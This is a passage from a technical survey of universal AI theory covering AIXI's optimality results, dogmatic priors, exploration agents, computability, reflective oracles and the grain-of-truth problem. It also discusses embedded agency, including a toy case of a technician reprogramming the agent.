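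so the average extra loss per cycle goes to zero. He shows that no such bound is possible for active agents in general. Suppose that exactly one of $2^{20}$ actions earns a reward, always the same one, and the agent learns nothing else from a wrong action. About 20 bits are enough to describe the right action, but an unlucky agent needs more than a million attempts to find it. Solomonoff's predictor would make at most about 20 errors on a sequence with a 20-bit program, because it sees the correct symbol after each mistake.

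*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes two senses in which an agent can act optimally in the long run. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if the difference $V_\mu^*(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})$ goes to zero in every environment $\mu$ of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of these differences over time goes to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough. Hutter had conjectured in his book that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, because researchers had generally assumed that Bayesian agents balance exploration and reward in a principled way.

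### Problems that no agent can solve

Some of AIXI's failures are unavoidable. Hutter's 2003 account gives an example with two environments and two actions, 0 and 1. In one environment, an agent that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 in every cycle, and an agent that starts with 1 never gets any reward. In the other environment, the rewards are reversed. The agent has to choose its first action without any evidence about which environment it is in, so a deterministic agent earns nothing in one of the two. An agent that tosses a coin earns half the maximum on average in both, but any agent that does better than this in one environment does worse in the other.

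Hutter thinks it is unfair to blame an agent too much for a single wrong decision when it had too little information. He suggests counting the wrong choices an agent makes given its own history, so that a fatal first action counts as one mistake instead of a lifetime of lost rewards. An agent can also be asymptotically optimal despite a fatal action, because every action after it is worth nothing and so any choice is optimal.

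Even by this lenient standard, Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, if the discounts are computable. The proof uses two buttons, "up" and "down". With a discount of 10% per cycle, it works as follows:

1. In the first environment, "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing. Three presses of "down" in a row would reduce the agent's value at that point to at most $0.729\times0.5$, or about 0.36. A strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so there is some cycle $T$ after which it never does it again.
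2. The second environment is the same, except that three presses of "down" in a row after cycle $T$ unlock a prize. The third press pays 1, and so does every later press of "down".
3. The agent receives the same percepts in both environments, so it acts the same in both. It never finds the prize, and its value stays at or below 0.5.
4. An agent that starts pressing "down" gets 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, which is worth 0.81.

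In this case the agent loses at least 0.31. For other discounts the number of presses changes, but the loss is always at least 1/4. The second environment is computable because its program needs only the number $T$, not a program for the agent.

Weak asymptotic optimality is possible with ordinary discounting, but Lattimore and Hutter show that no computable policy achieves it, because an environment can contain a copy of the policy and reward only the action that the policy would not take. They also show that with discounts of $1/(k(k+1))$, even an incomputable policy can't achieve it. Under these discounts, an agent at age $t$ places half of its total weight on the next $t$ cycles. To rule out an undiscovered reward, it would have to experiment for as long as it has already run, which would lower its average.

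### Bad priors

The agent with the flat machine failed because of an unlucky prior. Leike and Hutter show how to construct a prior that makes AIXI follow almost any policy we like. Choose a computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$ and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

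$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal mixture, because it contains every candidate with a positive weight. Leike and Hutter call the prior "dogmatic".

While the agent obeys $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so the punishing environment $\nu$ keeps its weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If the agent deviates, it can expect a value of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, even if $\xi$ predicts the maximum value for deviating. It therefore obeys as long as $\xi$ predicts a value above $\varepsilon$ for $\pi$.

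Suppose $\pi$ always presses $\mathtt{b}$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, and the agent faces the standard parity machine. The agent is about 95% certain that pressing $\mathtt{a}$ would end all rewards, so it expects less than 0.05 from trying it. Pressing $\mathtt{b}$ brings only 0.1 per cycle, but that is enough to keep the agent following $\pi$. Its estimate of its own value still converges to the correct 0.1.

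A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI bad at prediction tasks. If $\pi$ predicts every third bit correctly, AIXI may get only a third of the bits right, fewer than an agent that guesses at random. The prior can do this unless the agent cares only about the next reward.

Leike and Hutter's other construction works for agents with two actions and a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles. The universal machine treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a key and swaps the agent's actions wherever the key contains a 1. Since AIXI averages over all keys, it expects the same percepts whatever it does, so every policy is optimal by AIXI's own standards.

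Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural universal machine, so we can't simply insist on using one. Markus Müller tried to derive one in 2010 from how easily universal machines simulate each other, and showed that this approach can't produce one. We could instead require short translators between the chosen machine and some reference machine. This would exclude the machine with keys if the lifetime is long, because its programs need $m$ extra bits. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude, because in the example with $\varepsilon=0.05$ it needs only five extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to contain $\pi$, but "always press $\mathtt{b}$" is a very short program. We would also still have to choose the reference machine.

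Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that every policy is Pareto optimal, so AIXI's Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish it from other policies. Suppose a rival policy did at least as well as a policy $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies would have to choose different actions after some history that both can reach. One computable environment reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts like $\pi$ at that point, and 0 forever to any other agent. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The program for this environment has to store only a finite history and one action, so the argument works even if $\pi$ is incomputable.

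The choice of prior matters less in some smaller classes of environments. In ergodic Markov decision processes, for example, an agent that uses a mixture becomes optimal if it looks further and further ahead over time.

### Agents that explore more

Several agents keep the mixture but explore more than AIXI does. Lattimore and Hutter's agent acts on the first environment in its list that is consistent with the history, except during occasional bursts of random actions. It starts a burst in cycle $n$ with probability $1/n$, and the burst lasts about $\log n$ cycles. It would start about 14 bursts in its first million cycles. The bursts are rare enough to have little effect on the average reward, and they eventually become long enough to find any reward that matters under ordinary discounting. The agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments.

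William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling for bandit-type problems in 1933. In Leike's version, the agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for it until most of the discounted future has passed, and then draws again. Leike proved that the agent's value converges to the optimal value, including in stochastic environments.

In the example with the flat machine, the Thompson agent draws the standard machine once in 129 attempts on average. If each attempt lasts 22 cycles, this takes about 2,800 cycles. The agent then presses $\mathtt{a}$ once and $\mathtt{b}$ 21 times and gets about 19 rewards, whereas the flat machine would have given about 2. From then on, the standard machine has nearly all the weight. AIXI would refuse this experiment in every cycle because it would expect to lose slightly more reward than it gained.

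BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, explores when it expects to learn enough. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of the weights and calculates how much it could expect to reduce this entropy. If the reduction is above a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, which falls to zero over time, it spends a while gathering as much information as it can. Otherwise it acts like AIXI for one cycle. With weights of 1/129 and 128/129, the entropy is about 0.065 bits, so the agent would try button $\mathtt{a}$ once the threshold had fallen a little below that. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for every choice of universal machine, so a dogmatic prior can only delay its exploration.

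The drawback is that BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter therefore doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good standard. An agent can meet it by entering a trap where its actions no longer make any difference. The standard is more meaningful if the environment always lets the agent recover from its mistakes. Leike shows that, under some conditions on the discounts, asymptotic optimality then implies that the average reward lost per cycle goes to zero.

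#### Learning values without a model

Kim and Lee's agent AIQI doesn't use $\xi$ at all. It averages over hypotheses about its own discounted future rewards and picks the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small probability $\tau$ it chooses an action at random. Kim and Lee prove that for any $\varepsilon>0$ there are settings with which its value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. With a discount of 10% per cycle and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the following settings are sufficient:

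| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability of a random action, $\tau$ | 0.001 |
| Number of future rewards that AIQI adds up | 66 |
| Number of levels to which it rounds the sum | 1,000 |
| Cycles between the sums it inserts into the history | 104 |

This doesn't contradict Lattimore and Hutter's lower bound of 1/4, which applies to deterministic policies. AIQI never stops taking random actions, so there is no cycle $T$ after which it is certain not to press "down" three times in a row. But convergence can be extremely slow. If AIQI pressed "down" only by chance, it would do so three times in a row about once in eight billion cycles.

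The proof first shows that the agent's predictions for each action become accurate. The chosen action is then nearly the best one, assuming the agent continues with its current policy afterwards. Kim and Lee show that if this is true in every situation the agent could soon reach, the whole policy must be nearly optimal. Random actions are essential because they provide evidence about actions the agent would otherwise avoid. The same argument repairs an earlier proof for Self-AIXI, an agent from 2023 that predicts both its environment and its own behavior, if that agent also takes random actions.

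The theorem requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true distribution of its future rewards, a condition Kim and Lee call a grain of truth. These rewards depend on what AIQI will do, which depends on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee satisfy the condition by giving the hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

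AIQI also makes worse use of other agents' experience than AIXI. Suppose both agents study a long record from the standard parity machine in which someone tossed a coin to choose each button. For both, a reward loses 80% of its value with each cycle of delay. When the count is even, the best plan is to press $\mathtt{a}$ and then always $\mathtt{b}$, which is worth 0.18, compared with 0.1 for always pressing $\mathtt{b}$. AIXI can work this out from the record if the true machine has gained nearly all the weight. AIQI has learned only what each button is worth if the coin tosses continue afterwards. That is 0.082 for $\mathtt{a}$ and 0.098 for $\mathtt{b}$, so it presses $\mathtt{b}$. Kim and Lee prove that such failures can persist however long the record is, even in cases where AIXI would become optimal.

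Random exploration is also dangerous where mistakes are permanent. If one of two buttons breaks the machine for good, AIQI with $\tau=0.001$ presses it by chance after about 2,000 cycles on average, even if it has learned to expect the damage. It then receives no more rewards, but it still counts as asymptotically optimal because no policy could do better on a broken machine.

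## When the true environment is not among the candidates

The convergence proofs for AIXI assume that the learning problem is realizable, meaning that the true environment $\mu$ has a positive weight in the mixture $\xi$. Leike and Hutter consider this assumption rather weak for AIXI because its class of candidates is extremely large, but they note that Bayesian agents typically work well only when it holds. The assumption fails if the environment contains another AIXI, and it is hard even to state for an agent that is part of the world it is learning about.

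### Where the proofs use the assumption

By dominance, $\xi$ gives every percept sequence at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability. If $w(\mu)=0$, this guarantees only that $\xi$ is not negative, and the bound on the total prediction error, $\tfrac12\ln(1/w(\mu))$, becomes infinite. Kim and Lee's proof uses dominance to show that every event with positive true probability also has positive probability under the mixture, a property called absolute continuity. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem about predictions of the whole future requires only this property.

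Leaving $\mu$ out of the candidates is sometimes harmless. Suppose a machine's first reward has an incomputable probability, and the machine then behaves like the standard parity machine. No candidate matches it exactly, but one gives the first reward with probability 1/2 and is otherwise identical. That candidate gives every percept sequence at least half of its true probability, so the mixture still dominates $\mu$ and its predictions converge to those of $\mu$.

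In other cases the errors never stop. Suppose that an agent at the standard parity machine considers only two candidates, one in which $\mathtt{b}$ always gives a reward with probability 0.9 and one in which it always does so with probability 0.1. Each reward from $\mathtt{b}$ multiplies the odds in favor of the first candidate by 9, and each missing reward divides them by 9. The agent presses $\mathtt{b}$ once, then twice, then four times, then eight times and so on, with a single press of $\mathtt{a}$ between these blocks. The parity changes from one block to the next, so the agent starts each new block trusting the wrong candidate. Outweighing the old evidence takes about a third of the block, so the agent's predictions are badly wrong for about a third of its presses of $\mathtt{b}$, forever. If the parity machine were a third candidate, even with a weight of one in a million, the expected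 sum of the squared errors would be at most 6.9.

### How hard AIXI is to compute

Leike and Hutter prove that no program can compute AIXI, whichever universal machine we choose. Suppose one could. Then another program could act as an adversarial environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment would be one of AIXI's candidates, with some weight $w$.

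When AIXI acts in this environment, it gets only zeros. Its estimate of its own value converges to the true value, 0, so it eventually falls below $w$. But the adversarial environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight is still at least $w$, and deviating in that environment has value 1. AIXI should therefore expect at least $w$ from deviating, which is more than it expects from its own policy. This is a contradiction, because AIXI's policy maximizes its own estimate of value.

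Some incomputable functions can still be approximated. A function is limit computable if a program can output a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, even if we can't tell how close the current guess is. For example, we can guess that a program runs forever and change our answer if we see it stop. Leike and Hutter argue that any model of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research.

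AIXI's original definition for an infinite lifetime fails this test on some universal machines. One reason is that ties between actions are hard to detect, but this problem disappears if the agent accepts any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The other reason is the iterative definition of value, which excludes rewards if the percepts later stop. Under this definition, the agent prefers a reward of 0.01 followed by zeros forever to a reward of 1 after which the environment ends. Under the recursive definition, which is also easier to compute, the agent prefers the reward of 1.

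| Agent with an infinite lifetime | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIμ | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI, recursive value | at most one level above limit computable | limit computable |
| AIXI, iterative value | at most two levels above, and not limit computable on some universal machines | at most one level above, and not limit computable on some universal machines |

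One level above limit computable means that the guessing program would also need a device that solves the halting problem.

### Two AIXIs in one game

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin in every cycle. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the second player is AIXI and each player's only percept is a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The first player's environment then consists of the rules and AIXI's policy.

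If a program could compute this environment, it could also compute AIXI's choices, because the first player's action and reward reveal which side AIXI showed. The first player could make AIXI lose every cycle by matching its choice each time. We could then use the program to compute what AIXI does after any number of zeros, which is all we need to build the adversarial environment. So this environment is not computable. It isn't lower semicomputable either, because it always produces a percept, and any lower semicomputable environment that always does so is computable. It is therefore not among AIXI's candidates.

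Adding more candidates does not solve the problem by itself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. If we add environments that contain AIXI, the optimal agent for the larger class will usually be harder to compute than AIXI, and the class will lack environments that contain this new agent.

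Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever and choose the best response to their beliefs about each other. They proved that if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning they give some probability to the strategies the others actually use, the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

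Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each strategy cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. The best response to an opponent who will stop cooperating in round 50 is to stop in round 49, which is also a strategy in the class. But if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer belong to the class.

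### Reflective oracles

If two players try to predict each other by simulation, the first simulates the second, who simulates the first, and neither ever finishes. To avoid this, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed in 2015 that all players consult the same reflective oracle, the device that AIQI's hypotheses also use. A player can ask the oracle whether a program $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with a probability greater than a fraction $p$. The programs may toss coins and consult the oracle themselves.

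A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of the answer. This causes no contradiction because the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$, which is 1/2 here. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and both answers are allowed. Any other mixture would be inconsistent. If the oracle answered "yes" 70% of the time, for example, the program would output 1 only 30% of the time, and the oracle would have to answer "no" every time.

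The oracle also handles programs that may never finish. Suppose that a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer "yes" if $p$ is below 0.3 and "no" if it is above 0.5. Between these values, either answer is allowed. The stricter definition from 2025 requires a single number $q$ in this range, with the answer "yes" below $q$ and "no" above it. We can find $q$ by asking about one fraction after another, and then treat the program as if it output 1 with probability $q$ and 0 with probability $1-q$. Every program then yields a complete probability distribution. No ordinary program can list exactly the computable environments, but we can list all programs and use the oracle to complete the distributions of those that may run forever.

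Leike and colleagues use this to solve the grain of truth problem in four steps:

1. The candidates are all environments that a coin-tossing program can compute with the help of a fixed reflective oracle. They include every computable environment.
2. A program with the oracle can also compute a mixture of all these candidates, so the mixture is itself a candidate.
3. For every candidate, a program with the oracle can carry out an optimal policy.
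4. The best policy for the mixture is therefore one that such a program can carry out. An environment made up of a computable game and other agents with such policies is again a candidate.

The third step has to deal with ties. If the agent can choose between actions α and β, it asks the oracle whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2, where the program's true probability of doing so is

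$$\tfrac12\big(V^*(h\alpha)-V^*(h\beta)+1\big)$$

and $V^*(h\alpha)$ is the value of taking α after the history $h$ and acting optimally from then on. The agent takes α if the answer is "yes" and β if it is "no". At the parity machine with an odd count and a discount of 10% per cycle, button $\mathtt{a}$ is worth 0.729 and button $\mathtt{b}$ 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program outputs 1 with probability 0.4145, so the oracle says "no" and the agent presses $\mathtt{b}$. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is optimal. The agent never has to detect the tie.

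Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm assigns answers to the first $k$ questions, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$, and runs the programs involved for $k$ steps to check for contradictions. It then moves on to $k+1$ questions, backtracking whenever it can't extend its answers without a contradiction. The answers eventually settle, though nobody can tell when. The oracle can't be used to solve the halting problem, because its random answers hide the necessary information.

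Wyeth and Hutter consider the resulting agent, reflective AIXI, an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because it can be approximated in the limit, whereas exact AIXI may be harder to compute. But reflective AIXI is a different agent from the original. If its oracle is limit computable, so are all its candidate environments, so it still can't model the original AIXI if that agent is not limit computable.

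### What agents with a grain of truth learn

A grain of truth lets agents learn to predict each other, but it doesn't guarantee good play. Leike and colleagues describe two agents that play matching pennies without knowing the game. Both have dogmatic priors that make them expect punishment for deviating from a fixed policy. The first agent repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time and the second one third. Each could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but the expected punishment keeps it from trying. If the agents use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response goes to 1 in any computable game. This guarantee covers only histories that actually occur.

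Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended these results in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). The 2016 paper suggested that reflective oracles satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions but did not construct the necessary class of strategies. The 2025 paper constructs this class and proves that players who know the repeated game they are playing come close to a Nash equilibrium. It also corrects the earlier claim that players must know the others are Bayesian. The new oracle has separate types for actions and percepts and allows more than two of each, whereas the original handled only binary outputs.

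Two older impossibility results seemed to rule out such a solution. John Nachbar had shown that several plausible requirements conflict. One of them is that for every randomizing strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomizing strategy was reasonably likely to take. The new class violates this requirement. One of its strategies queries the oracle in cycle $t$ about what program number $t$ would do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class has some number $t$, so in cycle $t$ it takes an action that the strategy doing the opposite would never take.

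Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that adding a small random number to the payoffs makes learning fail. In matching pennies, rational players randomize only if both actions have exactly the same value, which is almost never the case after the change. The 2025 paper replies that its class is countable, so it excludes changes by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also complete unfinished programs in a way that makes the two values exactly equal.

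Wyeth and his co-authors admit that it is hard to justify assuming that all players share one oracle. They suggest that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### An agent inside its environment

The types of $\pi$ and $\nu$ put the agent outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter mention a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but is not computed by the game. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) pictures a wall with two slits, one for observations and one for actions. A real agent is made of the same matter as the rest of the world, and in *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) conclude that it must optimize an environment that is not of type "function".

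Suppose the first press of $\mathtt{a}$ at the parity machine alerts a technician, who replaces the agent's program with one that always presses $\mathtt{a}$. Over three cycles, an agent that starts with $\mathtt{a}$ earns nothing, while an agent that always presses $\mathtt{b}$ earns 0.3 on average. The history distribution $\nu^\pi$ can't represent the replacement because it uses the same function $\pi$ in every cycle.

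But an environment can reproduce the consequences. Let $\nu$ behave like the standard parity machine until the first press of $\mathtt{a}$, and then return a reward of 0 whatever the agent does. In this environment AIμ presses $\mathtt{b}$ three times, which is the right decision. The same method works for broken hardware if $\nu$ ignores actions that the hardware can no longer carry out. It can also work for damaged memory. If someone deletes one press of $\mathtt{a}$ from the agent's records, the agent gets the parity wrong, and it looks to the agent as if the machine changed parity by itself, which an environment can do.

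The method fails when the consequences depend on the agent's program. If the technician reads the old program before writing the new one, $\nu$ needs $\pi$ as an input, as with the predictors in Newcomb's problem. The environment could instead contain a copy of the program, but it may then be incomputable if the agent is AIXI. The agent also can't learn about the replacement from its own experience, just as it can't learn from its own death. It would need earlier evidence, such as seeing the technician reprogram another agent. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) warns that an agent that does not recognize that others might alter its memory or computer may tend toward very risky behavior.

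#### Shared computation

Soares's Heating Up game concerns the computation behind an action. A box contains ten prizes, and an agent may take one. It can also crack the box open and take all ten, but this requires reversing a hash, which is designed to take an extremely large amount of computation. If a thermometer detects too much heat from the agent's computer, the box destroys the prizes.

Suppose one agent calculates the code and another has it in memory from the start. Both give the box the same code after the same history, but the first gets 0 because it overheated, and the second gets 10. No single function $\nu(e\mid h,a)$ can return both results, because its inputs don't include how the agent arrived at its action.

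Sharing a computer with the environment also limits which worlds an agent can consider. Soares describes a predictor that considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits and runs each of them for at most $t$ steps per turn. With $l=20$ and $t=1{,}000$, it may have to run about a million programs, for a total of up to a billion steps per turn. A world that contains this predictor has to carry out all of those steps, but each of the predictor's hypotheses is limited to 1,000 per turn, so the predictor, as Soares puts it, assigns zero probability to its own existence. AIXI has no such time limit, but it is incomputable, so no computable world can contain it.

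Soares uses the term "naturalized induction" for learning about a world that contains the learner, and he leaves three questions open. The first is which worlds could contain a given algorithm, because nobody has defined exactly what it means for a world to contain an algorithm. The second is how to score a learner that can build new sensors or make the world easier to predict. The third is how to weight the possible worlds.

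### Repairs that change the types

Reflective AIXI keeps the type of $\nu$ and enlarges the class of candidates. Other proposals change the type of the hypotheses themselves:

| Agent | What a hypothesis describes | Type |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI and reflective AIXI | the environment | $(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^*\times\mathcal{A}\to\Delta\mathcal{E}$ |
| Self-AIXI | the environment and, separately, the agent's policy | the type above, and $(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^*\to\Delta\mathcal{A}$ |
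| Embedded Bayesian agent | a universe that produces both actions and percepts | $(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^*\to\Delta(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})$ |
| Infra-Bayesian agent, in a simple form | a range of possible environments | $(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^*\times\mathcal{A}\to$ subsets of $\Delta\mathcal{E}$ |
| Space-time-embedded agent | how the agent's memory and code change | $\Pi^*\to\Delta\Pi$, where $\Pi$ is the set of possible contents |

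#### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that has a mixture $\xi$ of environments and a second mixture, $\zeta$, of policies that it might be following. In each cycle it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that its later actions will follow $\zeta$. It doesn't search through future plans as AIXI does.

Suppose Self-AIXI knows it faces the standard parity machine with an even count, that rewards lose 10% of their value per cycle, and that values run from 0 to 1. If it predicts that it will always press $\mathtt{b}$ later, pressing $\mathtt{a}$ now is worth 0.81 and pressing $\mathtt{b}$ is worth 0.1, so it presses $\mathtt{a}$. If it predicts that it will always press $\mathtt{a}$ later, pressing $\mathtt{a}$ now is worth 0 and pressing $\mathtt{b}$ is worth 0.01, so it presses $\mathtt{b}$. In both cases, the action is evidence against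 its prediction about itself, and the weights in $\zeta$ change accordingly.

The self-model can also describe the technician's visit, as a rule that the agent presses only $\mathtt{a}$ after the first $\mathtt{a}$. But Self-AIXI needs a second realizability assumption, that $\zeta$ includes its own policy. Catt and colleagues assumed this without constructing a suitable class of policies. The 2025 paper on grains of truth constructs one with a reflective oracle.

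#### Embedded Bayesian agents

Wyeth and Hutter point out that Self-AIXI assumes its policy and environment are independent. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues do not make this assumption. Their hypotheses are universes, which are joint distributions that let an agent treat its own action as evidence.

The preference for short programs favors universes with similar agents. For example, if one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two copies of it take little more than 1,000, while two unrelated agents of the same size take about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with such a prior, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other. They also use reflective oracles to ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses. Their agents then converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent responds optimally given its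 beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. This equilibrium can support cooperation that a Nash equilibrium rules out.

A universe can include a technician who changes the agent's behavior. But the hypotheses describe only actions and percepts, so they include the heat from a calculation only if that heat affects an action or a percept.

#### Infra-Bayesianism

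All the agents described so far need the true environment to be among their hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism weakens this requirement by using hypotheses that describe only some features of the world. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory, said embedded agency is closely related to non-realizability, the case where the true environment is not among the hypotheses. She said the standard view of reinforcement learning treats an agent as two channels and leaves out the physical world.

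A hypothesis might specify that the parity machine is standard until the first press of $\mathtt{a}$, and that after that, pressing $\mathtt{b}$ is rewarded with probability at least 0.5. The agent judges each policy by its worst case. Pressing $\mathtt{b}$ three times guarantees an expected total reward of 0.3, and pressing $\mathtt{a}$, $\mathtt{b}$, $\mathtt{b}$ guarantees 1. If the hypothesis does not specify what happens after the first $\mathtt{a}$, the second plan guarantees nothing, and the agent presses $\mathtt{b}$ throughout. These guarantees hold even if the later rewards follow a rule that no program can compute, as long as what the hypothesis specifies is true.

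This alone does not make the agent part of the world, because such a hypothesis still takes the agent's actions as inputs. Kosoy and Alexander Appel later developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, which AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) presents as an approach to naturalized induction.

#### Space-time-embedded agents

Orseau and Ring remove the separation in two stages. In the first, the agent proposes an action and a program for its next step, and the environment returns an observation and the program that will actually run. The technician's visit is then an ordinary output of the environment. An environment that can read the agent's code can treat agents differently. For every agent, some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1, so no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run.

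In the second stage, the environment also computes the agent. If $\pi_t$ stands for the contents of the agent's memory at time $t$, including its code, the value is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

where $\rho$ gives the probabilities of the next contents, $u$ measures how desirable the sequence so far is, and $\gamma_t$ is the discount. There are no actions, percepts or maxima in this formula. The only choice is the initial program $\pi_1$, which the programmers choose from all programs up to a certain length.

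Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells and earns 1 at each step when a certain pattern, its "heart", is intact. Other patterns drift in and can destroy the heart, so a good initial program has to avoid them. The boundary between the agent and its environment may soon disappear.

Soares objects that $\rho$ must already contain our beliefs about the world, so the formula explains little about how an agent could learn them. Wyeth and Hutter agree that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

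### The case for keeping the separation

Defenders of the original types can argue that percepts carry enough information about the agent's own body. In a comment on *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015), Soares's LessWrong post about his paper, the user benjyhirsch asked why the agent's observations couldn't include information about its embedding. In the Heating Up game, for example, sensors could report the heat from the agent's hardware. If the agent calculates the code over several cycles, the rising temperature becomes part of the history, and $\nu$ can make the destruction of the prizes depend on it. The sensors don't help if the agent finishes the calculation within one cycle, because the box may be gone before the next percept arrives.

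The separation also makes learning easier. Because $\nu$ gives no probabilities to actions, Hutter's error bound holds however the agent chooses them, even though AIXI is harder to compute than any of its candidate environments. An agent that also predicts its own actions loses this guarantee, because the bound then requires its policy to be among its hypotheses too.

Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI with a joint distribution can fail to learn even that the reward equals the action. It chooses its actions by maximizing reward instead of drawing them from its distribution, so its learning problem is unrealizable. Solomonoff's normalization fixes this failure for every deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether it also does so for environments that involve chance is an open question, and Wyeth and Hutter think a similar result is unlikely. They conclude that these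 difficulties justify Hutter's decision to build a separate mixture for environments that take actions as inputs.
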